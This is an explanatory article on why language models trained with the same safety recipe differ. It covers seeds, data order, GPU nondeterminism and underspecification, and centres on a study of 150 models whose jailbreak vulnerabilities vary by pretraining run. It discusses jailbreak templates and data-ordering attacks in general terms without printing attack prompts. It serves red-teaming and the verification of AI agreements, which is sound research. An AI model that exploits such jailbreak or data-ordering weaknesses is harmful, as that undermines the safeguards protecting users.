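# Outcome variance across AI training runs that follow the same safety recipe

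## What a training recipe fixes and what it leaves to chance

Training a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is partly random, so a developer who follows the same written procedure twice gets two different models. The two often score about equally well on average but can differ in particular behaviors, including some that matter for safety, such as which harmful requests they refuse. This spread in results is the procedure's outcome variance.

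Outcome variance is a problem for anyone who has to judge a model by how it was made. Suppose two states agree on a safety recipe that their developers must follow when training powerful models. A recipe specifies in writing the data, the model's architecture, the algorithm, the settings and the order of the training stages. A run is one execution of the recipe from start to finish, and it yields one model. A developer in one state then proves to an inspector from the other that it followed the recipe exactly. The inspector must decide what this implies about the model, which depends on how much the recipe leaves to chance.

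### Pretraining

A language model consists of billions of numbers, its weights, which turn a text into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts the weights in many small steps. At each step a program takes a batch of text, measures how badly the current weights predict it, and shifts every weight slightly so as to predict it better. In its simplest form the rule is

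θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η(t) · g(θ(t), B(t))

where θ stands for the weights, B for the batch, g for the gradient (the direction in which the prediction error grows fastest) and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Chance can enter through the starting weights θ(0), through the sequence of batches, and through tiny numerical errors in computing g.

Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which the model learns to predict text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents this stage unusually fully for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The recipe fixes the architecture, the batch size, the learning rate schedule and a data mix of about 5.9 trillion tokens. Setting each starting weight by hand would be impractical, so a random number generator draws them. The generator also shuffles the data, which determines the data order, the sequence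 in which training examples reach the model. Both the starting weights and the data order depend on the seed, the number that starts the generator.

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied this randomness in *PolyPythias* by training 45 small language models with the same code, settings and data, changing only the seed. Their software shuffles whole documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences, so a new seed cuts the text at different places and produces sequences that no other run has seen. For this reason they speak of "batch composition", which is slightly more precise than "data order".

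Some of what a recipe leaves open is unrelated to random number generation. The Olmo 3 team stretched the second half of the learning-rate schedule for its smaller model to cover the full dataset, and cut the schedule short for its larger one. Training also crashed and resumed. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model with 1.6 trillion parameters, describes sudden jumps in the prediction error during training. When these occurred, the developer's software rolled the run back a short way and temporarily switched to a more stable method. An inspector can check how a developer handled such events if the recipe contains a rule for them, but if it leaves them to the engineers' judgment, two honest teams can end up with different models even from the same seed.

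Many developers add a shorter midtraining stage on higher-quality data. The Olmo 3 team ran this stage twice with different seeds for its larger model, averaged the two sets of weights, and kept the average because it scored better than either. Because a final model can combine runs in this way, a recipe has to define what counts as "one run".

### Supervised fine-tuning and preference training

Most safety training happens in the later stages, together known as post-training, which shape how the model behaves toward users. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses. The smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model was trained on about 2.27 million of them, of which roughly 90,000, or 4 percent, came from three safety datasets. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights rather than new random ones, so once the examples are fixed, only their order is random.

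A training recipe can be very exact. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study of OLMo 2, lists the starting checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), exact dataset version and optimizer settings for each later stage. For midtraining, it even gives the seed, 42, that sets the order of the data.

Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better and one worse. A common method, direct preference optimization, raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. The Olmo 3 team used 200,000 prompts and had a strong model write the better responses and a much weaker model write the worse ones. If a recipe specifies a saved set of pairs, only their order is left to chance, but if it only describes how to generate them, their content is too, because the two models would write different responses the next time.

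Developers also make more choices in these stages than the word "recipe" suggests. For supervised fine-tuning of the larger model, the Olmo 3 team tried four learning rates in parallel, compared the resulting checkpoints on benchmarks and informal "vibe-test" questions, and merged two of them. An inspector who sees only the steps the team kept is looking at a recipe that was completed after the team saw these results.

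### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning the model writes its own training material. For each prompt it samples several responses, a grader scores them, and the update makes the high-scoring responses more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. In the version that Ettinger and colleagues use, the weight that response i receives in the update is its advantage,

A(i) = r(i) − mean(r)

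where r(i) is its score and the mean runs over all responses to the same prompt. The recipe fixes the prompts, the graders, the algorithm and the number of responses per prompt. It does not fix the responses.

*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) illustrates how much random sampling a training run can involve. Its two runs share the same prompts, seed and prompt order, and differ only in their starting checkpoint. Each step uses 256 prompts with 16 responses per prompt, which makes 81,920 responses over 20 steps. Some responses are thousands of tokens long, and each token is a random draw.

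These draws can decide what the model learns. For example, a model might give a harmful answer to a certain prompt one time in fifty, and a grader might score harmful answers 0 and all others 1. The probability that a group of 16 responses contains no harmful answer is about 72 percent (0.98 to the power of 16). In that case all the scores are equal, so every advantage is zero and the step does not make the harmful answer less likely. In the other 28 percent of cases, it does. This luck may average out over many steps, but there are few chances for that when the behavior is rare. Each update also changes the weights that generate the next responses, so an early difference between two runs carries forward into their later training data.

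The grader can also add variation. Olmo 3 uses fixed programs to check mathematics and code, but another language model to grade open-ended chat. DeepSeek had the model in training grade its own responses on tasks that are hard to check, so two runs would also have different graders. It then trained a single final model to match more than ten specialist models, again on responses that the final model sampled itself.

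Timing also matters. To keep chips busy, the Olmo 3 team let many machines generate responses independently and updated their weights mid-response, so a response can begin under one version of the model and end under the next. The speed of each machine affects which responses land in which batch. *DeepSeek-V4* points out that if a system restarts unfinished responses from scratch after a failure, short responses survive more often than long ones, which biases the model toward short answers. DeepSeek avoids this by logging every token and resuming where the response broke off.

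A recipe also has to specify when training stops. After releasing its larger reasoning model, the Olmo 3 team extended reinforcement learning from 750 steps to 2,300, stopping for lack of computing power. The model's score on the team's safety tests rose from 68.8 to 83.6. A recipe that specified the data and method but not the number of steps would describe both models.

### Hardware nondeterminism

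Fixing the seed does not fully determine a run. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can affect the total. A machine that keeps three significant digits computes (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because it rounds each sum down, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. Real chips keep more digits, so their errors are smaller. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives the example of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, whose sum differs in its last binary digits depending on the order.

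Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which developers train models, split a long sum among many units that work at once. In common training software, these units add their partial results to a shared total in whatever order they finish, and that order varies between executions. The software may also choose different algorithms for the same operation at different times. This causes hardware nondeterminism, small numerical differences between executions of the same program with the same seed, and these differences can grow during training. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing a single bit in the initial weights leads to a vastly different final model.

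Engineers can remove this source of chance, at least on fixed hardware and software. DeepSeek rewrote the relevant routines so that additions always happen in the same order, and reports little loss of speed. Earlier fixes slowed computation more. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that one reduced the speed of matrix multiplication by about 20 percent. Determinism makes a run repeatable, which helps inspectors check it, but doesn't make a good outcome more likely. The seed still determines which of the recipe's many possible models the run produces, and repeating the run reproduces that model even if it is a bad one.

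### Three reasons why test results differ

Different test results from two models trained with the same recipe do not by themselves show that training made the models different, because two other explanations are common.

A single model can give different answers to the same question. Chatbots normally draw each token at random from the probabilities that the model computes, so a model that complies with a harmful request half the time may refuse today and comply tomorrow. Always taking the most probable token doesn't remove all of this variation. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, note that the same model, prompt and software still give different outputs on different GPUs, because rounding differences can change which token ranks first when two are almost equally probable. According to *Reproducibility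 is the New Copyleft* (2026), the company Thinking Machines Lab traced most of the remaining variation to the batch size, the number of requests a server processes together, which depends on how many other people are using it. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* cites measurements on one model whose accuracy moved by up to nine percentage points with the batch size and the number and type of GPUs.

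The other explanation is measurement. Two tests with the same label can contain different questions, and two graders, which are often language models themselves, can score the same answer differently. If one grader counts a hesitant refusal as compliance, a model with the same weights will look more dangerous than it does under a grader that scores the refusal correctly.

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment that separates these explanations. Jailbreaks are prompts that wrap a harmful request in a form meant to get past a model's refusals. The researchers gave the same safety training to models from different pretraining runs. They separately varied the pretraining seed, which set both the initial weights and the data order, and the post-training seed, which set only the order of the examples. They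 also repeated one pretraining run twice on their own hardware with its original seed, so that the two repeats differed from each other only through hardware nondeterminism. Because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, they collected 20 responses from every model to every prompt. They also used a second automated grader and labeled a sample of responses by hand to account for grader error.

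Twenty responses to a single prompt give only a rough estimate of how often a model complies. If the true rate is 50 percent, an estimate from 20 independent responses has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Comparing two models over thousands of prompts is therefore much more informative than comparing them on one. Differences can be attributed to the models if they persist after repeated sampling with the same prompts and grader.

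### Process certificates and product certificates

An inspector can issue a process certificate, which states that a model came out of a particular recipe, or a product certificate, which states that the model has certain properties, such as having passed a named set of safety tests. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes much the same distinction between checking that developers generated their models "as claimed" and checking that the models "have the required properties".

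States have reasons to prefer the process certificate. Negotiators can write a training procedure into an agreement as a checklist of datasets, settings and number of steps, but specifying what a safe model does is harder. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn that the science of evaluating models is still at an early stage, so many important properties may go unverified even if the two sides solve every problem of access and security.

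Secrecy is another reason to use process certificates. A state that hands over a model's weights for testing lets the other side copy and use the model. Proving how the model was trained may reveal less, though this depends on the method, since the training data and code are sensitive too. Inspectors might, for example, repeat part of the training in a data center that both sides trust. Secure chips could in principle let an inspector test a model without seeing its weights, which would weaken this argument, but Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could withstand a well-resourced state.

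A process certificate says nothing about safety by itself. To get from the procedure to the model, the inspector has to reason in three steps:

1. The developer followed the recipe in producing this model.
2. The recipe reliably yields safe models.
3. Therefore this model is safe.

Proof that a developer followed the recipe, however strong, supports only the first step. Baker and colleagues state that whether a technical rule achieves its policy aim needs a separate analysis. Evidence about outcome variance concerns the second step, the claim that P(safe | R) is close to 1, where R is the recipe and the probability covers all the seeds, data orders, sampled responses and hardware effects that R permits. If one run in twenty produces an unsafe model, then even perfect proof that the developer followed R leaves a 5 percent chance that the model being inspected is unsafe, assuming the developer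 did not choose among several runs.

The second premise fails if the spread between runs is wide enough, or their average close enough to the agreement's safety threshold, for some runs to cross it. Runs can differ in many ways and all stay on the safe side, so variation alone does not defeat the premise. A single well-behaved model shows only that the recipe can produce one, so it cannot rule out that other runs would cross the threshold.

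## Why identically trained models generalize differently

Many different sets of weights fit the same training data about equally well, and which set a run produces depends partly on chance. The resulting models behave alike on inputs that resemble the training data but can behave differently on others. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data, meaning new examples from the same source as the training data.

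### Many solutions to one problem

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic. Its two unknowns are β, the rate at which infected people infect others, and D, the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak almost everyone is still susceptible, so infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. The early data determine this rate but not β and D separately. For example, β = 1.3 with D = 1 and β = 0.4 with D = 10 both give a growth rate of 0.3 per day. Yet the first pair implies that about 3 percent of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 40 percent. A program that fits the early data can return either pair, depending on its starting value of D.

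A language model has billions of parameters, and many different settings of them can fit the same training data. Suppose a safety dataset contains many dangerous requests, each followed by a refusal. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests and a model that has learned to refuse requests containing certain words can both fit these examples. They behave differently only on inputs that the dataset does not cover, such as a dangerous request in unusual wording.

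Underspecification differs from the more familiar problem of misleading data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Because the marks did help predict the diagnosis in the training images, every run of that recipe would tend to learn the same flaw, and an inspector could find it by testing one model. When a recipe is underspecified, different runs can have different flaws, so testing one model may not reveal the flaws in another.

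### How data order affects the weights

It may seem that the order of the training data should not matter, since the model sees all of it either way. This is true only as a first approximation. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, write the result of one pass through N batches as

θ(N+1) = θ(1) − η Σ(j) ∇Lⱼ + η² Σ(j) Σ(k<j) ∇∇Lⱼ ∇Lₖ + O(N³η³)

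θ and η are again the weights and the learning rate. Lⱼ is the prediction error on batch j, ∇Lⱼ is its gradient, and ∇∇Lⱼ describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. All derivatives are taken at θ(1).

The first sum adds the gradients of all the batches and has the same value in any order. The double sum includes only pairs in which batch k came before batch j. In each pair, batch k has already changed the weights, which changes batch j's gradient. Swapping the two batches therefore puts a different product in the sum. The double sum is multiplied by η², so the effect of data order is second order in the learning rate.

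Batch order can change the result of training even in a model with a single weight. Suppose the weight θ starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1. Batch A has the gradient θ − 1, which pulls the weight toward 1, and batch B has the gradient 3(θ + 1), which pulls it more strongly toward −1. Training on A and then B gives −0.23, while training on B and then A gives −0.17. Adding the two updates computed at the starting weight gives −0.20 for either order, and the order-dependent term subtracts or adds 0.03. With a learning rate ten times smaller, that term would be a hundred times smaller.

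In *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021) derived this expansion for the simplest form of gradient descent, assuming that the learning rate multiplied by the number of batches is small. They call this an extreme approximation because a real pass contains many batches. The equation shows why batch order matters but not how much it matters in practice, where the omitted terms may also be important. It also implies that whoever chooses the order has some influence over the finished model.

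### Different strategies behind equal scores

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, showed early on how large such differences can be. They fine-tuned one pretrained copy of BERT, a Google language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in their data order and in the starting weights of the small final layer that outputs the verdict. On held-out examples, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. On average, any two models gave the same answer to 93.1 percent of these examples.

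The researchers then tested the models on sentence pairs designed to defeat a shortcut. In the training data, a sentence that reuses the words of another often follows from it, so a model can do well by checking for shared words. This shortcut fails when the subject and object are swapped, since "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". The models' accuracy on such pairs ranged from 0.0 to 66.2 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent. Performance was fairly consistent across seeds on five of the test's six broad categories.

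McCoy and colleagues suggested that the training error has many low points that are equally easy for a run to reach. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found support for this in the same models. They blended pairs of models weight by weight,

θ(α) = α θ(A) + (1 − α) θ(B)

and measured the error as α went from 0 to 1. Between two models that used the same strategy, the error stayed low. Between a model that relied on shared words and one that took account of grammar, it rose and then fell again. The two kinds of model sit in separate basins of the loss surface, which is the landscape one gets by plotting the prediction error against the weights.

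More training doesn't necessarily move a model out of its basin. Juneja and colleagues tracked this on a second task, recognizing duplicate questions. As training continued, some models near the edge of the shortcut basin drifted toward the other basin, while those near the center settled more firmly in place. This suggests that a small difference in data order can have a large effect if it tips a run into one basin early, because later training may reinforce the difference instead of averaging it out.

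The difference can also be confined to part of the network. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Brown, Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one of these BERT models to the late layers of another. When the two models came from different basins, joining them at an early layer barely reduced accuracy, but joining them in roughly the last quarter of the layers reduced it much more. The models had apparently learned the same general features and then used them differently.

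### Stress tests across seeds

D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language and predicting kidney injury. They used stress tests, which probe a specific property that ordinary held-out data doesn't measure. In one case they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, changing only the random seed. The copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, they averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

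A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. In the group's language experiments, results on one stress test were usually a poor predictor of results on another. An inspector therefore can't assume that a seed that produces good results on one unusual kind of input will do so on others.

The language experiments also showed that the pretraining seed can still affect a model's behavior after fine-tuning. The researchers pretrained BERT-Large five times and fine-tuned each result 20 times. On a task that required working out whom a pronoun refers to, all 100 models were between 96.0 and 96.5 percent accurate, but they differed in how much they relied on gender stereotypes about professions. Models from the same pretraining run tended to rely on these stereotypes to a similar degree.

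### Pretraining as a lottery

Few researchers can afford to pretrain a large language model many times, so Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, built an artificial world small enough for hundreds of pretraining runs. It contains 5,175 cities, each of which appears in the training text only as a code. The text states geometric facts, such as the distance between two cities, but never gives their coordinates, so a model has to form something like a map from these facts.

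The researchers pretrained 278 small models on this text, changing only the seed. They then fine-tuned each model on a new task: giving the angle between two lines connecting four cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all in the rest of the world. The test questions mixed the two groups, and an answer counted as correct if it was within 10 degrees.

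The final pretraining losses (average prediction errors) of all 278 runs fell within a 5 percent band, yet accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only 15 runs reached 0.30, while 216 scored 0.205 or lower, which the researchers treat as a failure to generalize. Most runs had still learned the task they were fine-tuned on. Median accuracy on new questions within a single group was 0.89, and the runs that failed on mixed questions did as well on these single-group questions as the runs that succeeded.

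Pretraining loss was little help in identifying the good runs. Of the 27 runs with the lowest loss, only 2 were among the best 15, about as many as expected by chance. Yang and Park also fine-tuned 266 of the runs from the checkpoint where each first reached the same loss, and accuracy still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45.

The fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed. The researchers fine-tuned each of seven pretrained models with 14 different seeds. The two that generalized well always scored above 0.31, and the two that generalized badly never scored above 0.10. Only the three borderline models varied much, one of them from 0.09 to 0.31. In a random sample of 43 pretrained models with ten fine-tuning seeds each, the pretraining seed accounted for 74 percent of the variance. Someone who repeated only the fine-tuning would therefore have greatly underestimated how much the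 full recipe's results vary.

A seed's success also seemed to depend on the combination of starting weights and data order. When the researchers paired the starting weights of ten runs with one another's data orders, a run's original score did not predict how its weights would do with other orders, or how its order would do with other weights. This evidence is tentative because they trained only one model per combination, but it suggests that nobody could approve starting weights in advance without also knowing the data order.

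Yang and Park tested whether the internal map causes the difference by transferring it from a good model to two poor ones. They trained the poor models to reproduce the good model's internal activations on ordinary pretraining text, then fine-tuned them while keeping their activations close to the good model's. Accuracy on mixed questions rose from 0.10 to 0.28 in one model and from 0.08 to 0.27 in the other. For comparison, they trained the same two models to match the good model's outputs instead. Their next-token predictions then agreed with the good model's slightly more often, but their accuracy on mixed questions was still only 0.07.

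Two further experiments support the causal interpretation. In the first, the researchers repeated the transfer from 274 models into one poor model. The poor model's accuracy after each transfer correlated at 0.70 with how well the source model could generalize when fine-tuning was restrained from changing that model's map. In the second, which used a separate version of the setup, supplying the cities' true coordinates directly raised accuracy from 0.17 to 0.90, while coordinates assigned to the wrong cities did not help.

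Later training could not always fix a bad map. When the pretraining text never related the Americas to the rest of the world, models formed two separate maps. Further training on the missing relations did not join the maps properly, and all 25 runs that received it still failed on the mixed questions. If something similar holds for safety, a model's response to safety training could depend on features of its pretraining that tests of its outputs have not revealed.

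That condition may not hold, because the setup is synthetic and small. The models had six layers and did only geometry. The transfer also recovered only part of the good models' advantage, and the researchers could not identify which property of the map made it good. They repeated the transfer in real language models with 160 million and 410 million weights, using made-up facts about people, cities and countries. At the larger size, the transfer raised one weak model's accuracy from 0.28 to between 0.47 and 0.56, but only when they copied activations from deep layers. Yang and Park say it is unknown whether the lottery occurs at larger scales.

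### How much of the variation is real

Some apparent differences between runs are luck on a particular test. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image classifier 60,000 times with different seeds. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points on the test set. When Jordan split the test set in two, the quarter of runs that did best on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points, so almost none of their advantage on the first half came from being better models.

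Jordan explains this by treating a run's errors on different images as independent, like tosses of biased coins. If ε(i) is the share of runs that misclassify image i, then accuracy on n images should have the variance

(1/n²) Σ(i) ε(i) (1 − ε(i))

even if all the runs are equally good overall. For this classifier the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. Subtracting the predicted variance from the observed variance leaves a real standard deviation of only about 0.03 points. This is the spread one would see on an unlimited supply of new images of the same kind.

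The same correction leaves much more variation in some cases. Jordan fine-tuned two versions of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. The real standard deviation was 0.21 points for BERT-Base but 2.08 points for the larger BERT-Large. Earlier researchers had found that BERT-Large is unstable in fine-tuning, and some had proposed remedies such as a lower learning rate and longer training. Part of this spread may therefore come from a poorly chosen recipe, and the result doesn't show that larger models vary more in general.

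Jordan also found more real variation on unfamiliar inputs. Among 1,000 image classifiers, its standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 points on sketches. This fits the stress test results. Test noise is also unlikely to explain the 66-point range that McCoy and colleagues found, since even a test of only 100 questions has a standard error of at most 5 points.

Runs with equal average accuracy can also disagree on individual inputs. In Jordan's example, only 36 percent of the runs classified a particular image correctly, although all the runs were about equally accurate overall. The average matters most for many uses, but an inspector may care a great deal about a single prompt that gets dangerous instructions out of one model and not another.

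Whether the identically trained models that do well on one test also do well on another depends on the task. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compares results on two test sets for certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that small changes to an input will not change the model's answer. The correlation between the two sets of results was at least 96.6 percent for models trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, but as low as 31.1 percent for models trained on images of frost on Mars.

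### What this predicts for frontier models

There is some evidence that variation shrinks as models grow. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, studied the Pythia models, a public family that includes the runs van der Wal and colleagues trained with different seeds. They compared five seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. To measure how far apart two models' predictions are, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

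KL(p ‖ q) = Σ(s) p(s) log(p(s) / q(s))

where p(s) and q(s) are the probabilities that the two models assign to a possible next token s. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

The models became more alike early in training, while they were learning how common each word is. They then diverged sharply as they began to use context, even though every model was getting better at prediction. After about 2,000 steps, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest models ended training about as far apart as they had started.

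Fehlauer and colleagues found that this convergence was uneven. Models trained from different seeds came to make very similar predictions for frequent words and for grammatical words such as "the", but their predictions for rare tokens ended up further apart than before training. The largest model tested was also tiny by current standards, since DeepSeek-V4 is about 3,900 times its size.

For bigger models, the evidence here covers only fine-tuning. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports three runs that fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion weights, on worked solutions to mathematics problems. At the end of training, the standard deviation across seeds was at most 1.6 percentage points on each of the eight benchmarks scored in percent. This is reassuring about the fine-tuning seed, but all three runs started from the same pretrained model, so the results can't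 show whether the pretraining seed matters.

On this evidence, two frontier models trained with the same careful recipe will probably score very similarly on broad benchmarks. They are more likely to differ on inputs that were rare in training, or on which the data left room for several strategies. Larger and more varied datasets should leave fewer such inputs, but some will probably remain. D'Amour and colleagues found differences even between versions of an image model pretrained on 300 million images. Across 30 fine-tuning runs, the standard deviation of its accuracy was 0.1 points on ordinary photographs and 1.9 points on photographs with very low contrast.

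Even small differences in how these models generalize could matter for safety, because attackers search for unusual inputs. D'Amour and colleagues showed, in a simplified mathematical model of a neural network, that a small input change chosen to harm one trained network could triple its error while barely affecting another that differed only in its random weights.

These studies don't show how large the differences between frontier models would be, or whether those differences would affect dangerous behavior. Safety training might cover the relevant situations so thoroughly that almost every run learns the same rule, or it might leave as much room for shortcuts as BERT's training data did. Chang and colleagues point out that the earlier studies of language models pretrained with many different seeds included no models trained to refuse harmful requests.

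## How much safety behavior varies between runs of one recipe

Models trained with the same recipe tend to comply with harmful requests about equally often, but differ noticeably in which jailbreaks work on them. The most direct evidence comes from Chang and colleagues, who compared models from separate pretraining runs that had all received the same safety training. They found that most of the difference arises in pretraining. Studies of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning offer some evidence about other behaviors, but they used only a few runs per setting.

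### An experiment with 150 models

DataDecide is a public collection of small language models for comparing pretraining datasets. For each of 25 datasets, it includes three one-billion-parameter models that were trained on 100 billion tokens and differ only in their pretraining seed. Chang and colleagues call the datasets "data recipes", but each specifies only the pretraining data.

The researchers post-trained these 75 models the same way, following the published OLMo 2 procedure. They used supervised fine-tuning on a mixture that includes refusals of harmful requests, then direct preference optimization, but left out the final reinforcement learning stages, which add no safety data. They post-trained each model twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models.

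Each model responded 20 times to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts from public benchmarks. An automated grader, WildGuard, labeled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. The share of non-refusals for a prompt measures how vulnerable the model is to it.

To compare two models, the researchers calculated the correlation between their non-refusal rates across all the prompts. The correlation is 1 if the two rates rise and fall together exactly, and 0 if they are unrelated. It measures whether the models are vulnerable to the same prompts and ignores their average level of vulnerability, so two models correlate perfectly even if one's non-refusal rate is ten points higher on every prompt.

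Sampling noise lowers the correlation, so even two identical models would correlate at less than 1. The researchers corrected for this with a formula that Charles Spearman published in 1904:

r(corrected) = r / √(ρ(a) · ρ(b))

Here r is the observed correlation, and ρ(a) and ρ(b) are the reliabilities of the two models' rates. Reliability is how strongly a model's rates would correlate with a second measurement of the same model. To estimate it, the researchers split the 20 responses into halves and calculated the correlation h between the rates in each half. Because each half had only 10 responses, they used ρ = 2h / (1 + h) to estimate the reliability for all 20.

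Correcting for sampling noise matters most when two models are very similar. In one set of twelve models, those that shared a pretraining run had an average observed correlation of 0.930. Dividing by their reliability of about 0.945 raises this to 0.984, so most of the apparent disagreement between these models was sampling noise.

### Which jailbreaks work

Whether two models failed on the same prompts depended mainly on whether they shared a pretraining run. The table gives averages over pairs of models.

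| Measure | Same pretraining run, new post-training seed | Same dataset, new pretraining run | Different dataset and pretraining run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected correlation | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
| Second model's vulnerability to the first model's worst tenth of prompts, relative to the first model's | 99.4% | 93.1% | 91.9% |
| Chance that a prompt that breaks one model at least nine times in ten also does so for the other | 75.0% | 60.9% | 58.7% |

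Squaring the correlation between two models' rates gives the share of the variation in one model's rates that the other's can account for. This share is about 97 percent for two models from the same pretraining run, about 66 percent for two models from separate pretraining runs with the same data and post-training, and about 61 percent for two models trained on different data. A model from a second run of an approved recipe therefore resembles the tested model only slightly more than a model pretrained on other data does. The three kinds of pair ranked in the same order for all 25 datasets.

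This agreement arises partly because most models refuse the plainest requests and comply with the strongest jailbreaks. To remove this overlap, Chang and colleagues used 1,212 prompts that combine 300 harmful requests with 91 templates, which are reusable texts that can carry different requests. For each model, they estimated how effective each template was and how hard each request was to refuse, then subtracted both effects. Pairs that shared a pretraining run were more strongly correlated than pairs that shared only a dataset, and the subtraction widened this gap from 0.210 to 0.525. The runs therefore differ most in how they respond to particular combinations of template and request.

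The most effective attack often differs between runs, so the choice of which attack to fix first depends on the run tested. The attack template that worked best on one model also worked best on the other in 67 percent of pairs that shared a pretraining run, but in 27 percent of pairs that shared only a dataset. Each template appeared in only 5 to 24 prompts, so some changes in which template ranked first could be noise between templates that are almost equally effective.

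Noise doesn't explain the larger reversals. When one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed on the other model in 2.2 percent of comparisons if both models came from the same pretraining run, and in 25.3 percent if they came from different runs. For leads of more than 20 points, the figures were 0.05 percent and 8.9 percent. Chang and colleagues conclude that a new pretraining run may need its own red-teaming, in which testers look for ways to make a model misbehave.

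Many jailbreaks still work across runs. The most effective prompts against one model were, on average, 93 percent as effective against a model from another run of the same recipe. A test set built from one run's failures would catch many of the next run's failures, but it could miss those specific to the new run.

Those failures are distinctive enough to identify a run. The researchers took one model from each of the 75 pretraining runs and compared non-refusal rates to find the model from the same run with the other post-training seed. They succeeded every time, and 98 percent of the time on average when they used only 50 randomly chosen prompts. The same method identified the dataset behind an unfamiliar run in only 24 of 50 attempts.

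Models from different runs agreed more on harmful requests without a jailbreak than on those with one. For the most closely studied dataset, the corrected correlation between runs was 0.890 without a jailbreak and 0.814 with one. Runs also differed in which harmless prompts they refused, with a correlation of 0.851.

Neither the starting weights nor the data order alone explains these differences. Models that shared only one of the two correlated no more closely than models that shared neither. Even repeating a pretraining run with its original seed produced models that differed nearly as much as models trained with a new seed.

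### How often a model complies

The pretraining data matters more for how often a model fails to refuse jailbreak prompts than for which prompts it fails to refuse. In Chang and colleagues' analysis of the 150 models, the dataset accounted for 49 percent of the variance in average non-refusal rate on these prompts, the pretraining run for 32 percent and the post-training seed for 19 percent. These estimates are rough, with 95 percent intervals of 12 to 70 percent for the dataset, 16 to 59 percent for the pretraining run and 11 to 37 percent for the post-training seed.

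Two runs of one recipe use the same dataset, so the variance between them comes only from the pretraining run and the post-training seed. The pretraining run accounts for about five eighths of it and the seed for the rest. Post-training order therefore considerably affects how often a model complies, though it barely changes which prompts are most likely to make it comply.

In a separate check that supports this, the same researchers trained three versions of OLMo 2 1B that differed only in the seed for preference training. The gap between the highest and lowest refusal rates was 2.8 to 7.6 percentage points, depending on the benchmark.

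The overall spread in the main experiment was also a few percentage points. According to the automated grader, the models failed to refuse 52.8 percent of the time on average, and a single model's rate typically lay 3.44 points from the average for its dataset. This spread was about as large as the typical difference between datasets. Ranking two datasets by testing one model from each gave the wrong order in 23.4 percent of comparisons.

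If the rates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3.44 points, about 2 percent of runs would exceed a safety limit set 7 points above the recipe's average, and about 19 percent would exceed a limit set 3 points above it.

### How far these results extend

The grader made many mistakes, mostly by counting refusals as compliance. Two of the researchers labeled a sample of responses by hand and found that about 30 percent were non-refusals, while the grader had labeled 55 percent that way. Chang and colleagues used this sample to adjust the average non-refusal rate from 52.8 to 27.8 percent. If the grader makes mistakes about equally often on every model, the same correction would also shrink the spread between runs by about half.

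Grading errors could also inflate the correlations. Two models from the same pretraining run often give nearly identical responses, so the grader may make the same mistakes on both. To test for this, the researchers labeled 1,200 responses from four models without seeing the grader's labels or knowing which model had written each response. With the researchers' labels, the correlation was still higher for pairs from the same pretraining run than for pairs from different runs. The difference was 0.156, compared with 0.203 using the grader's labels. The direction of the result therefore seems sound, but its size is less certain because the 95 percent interval runs from 0.036 to 0.294.

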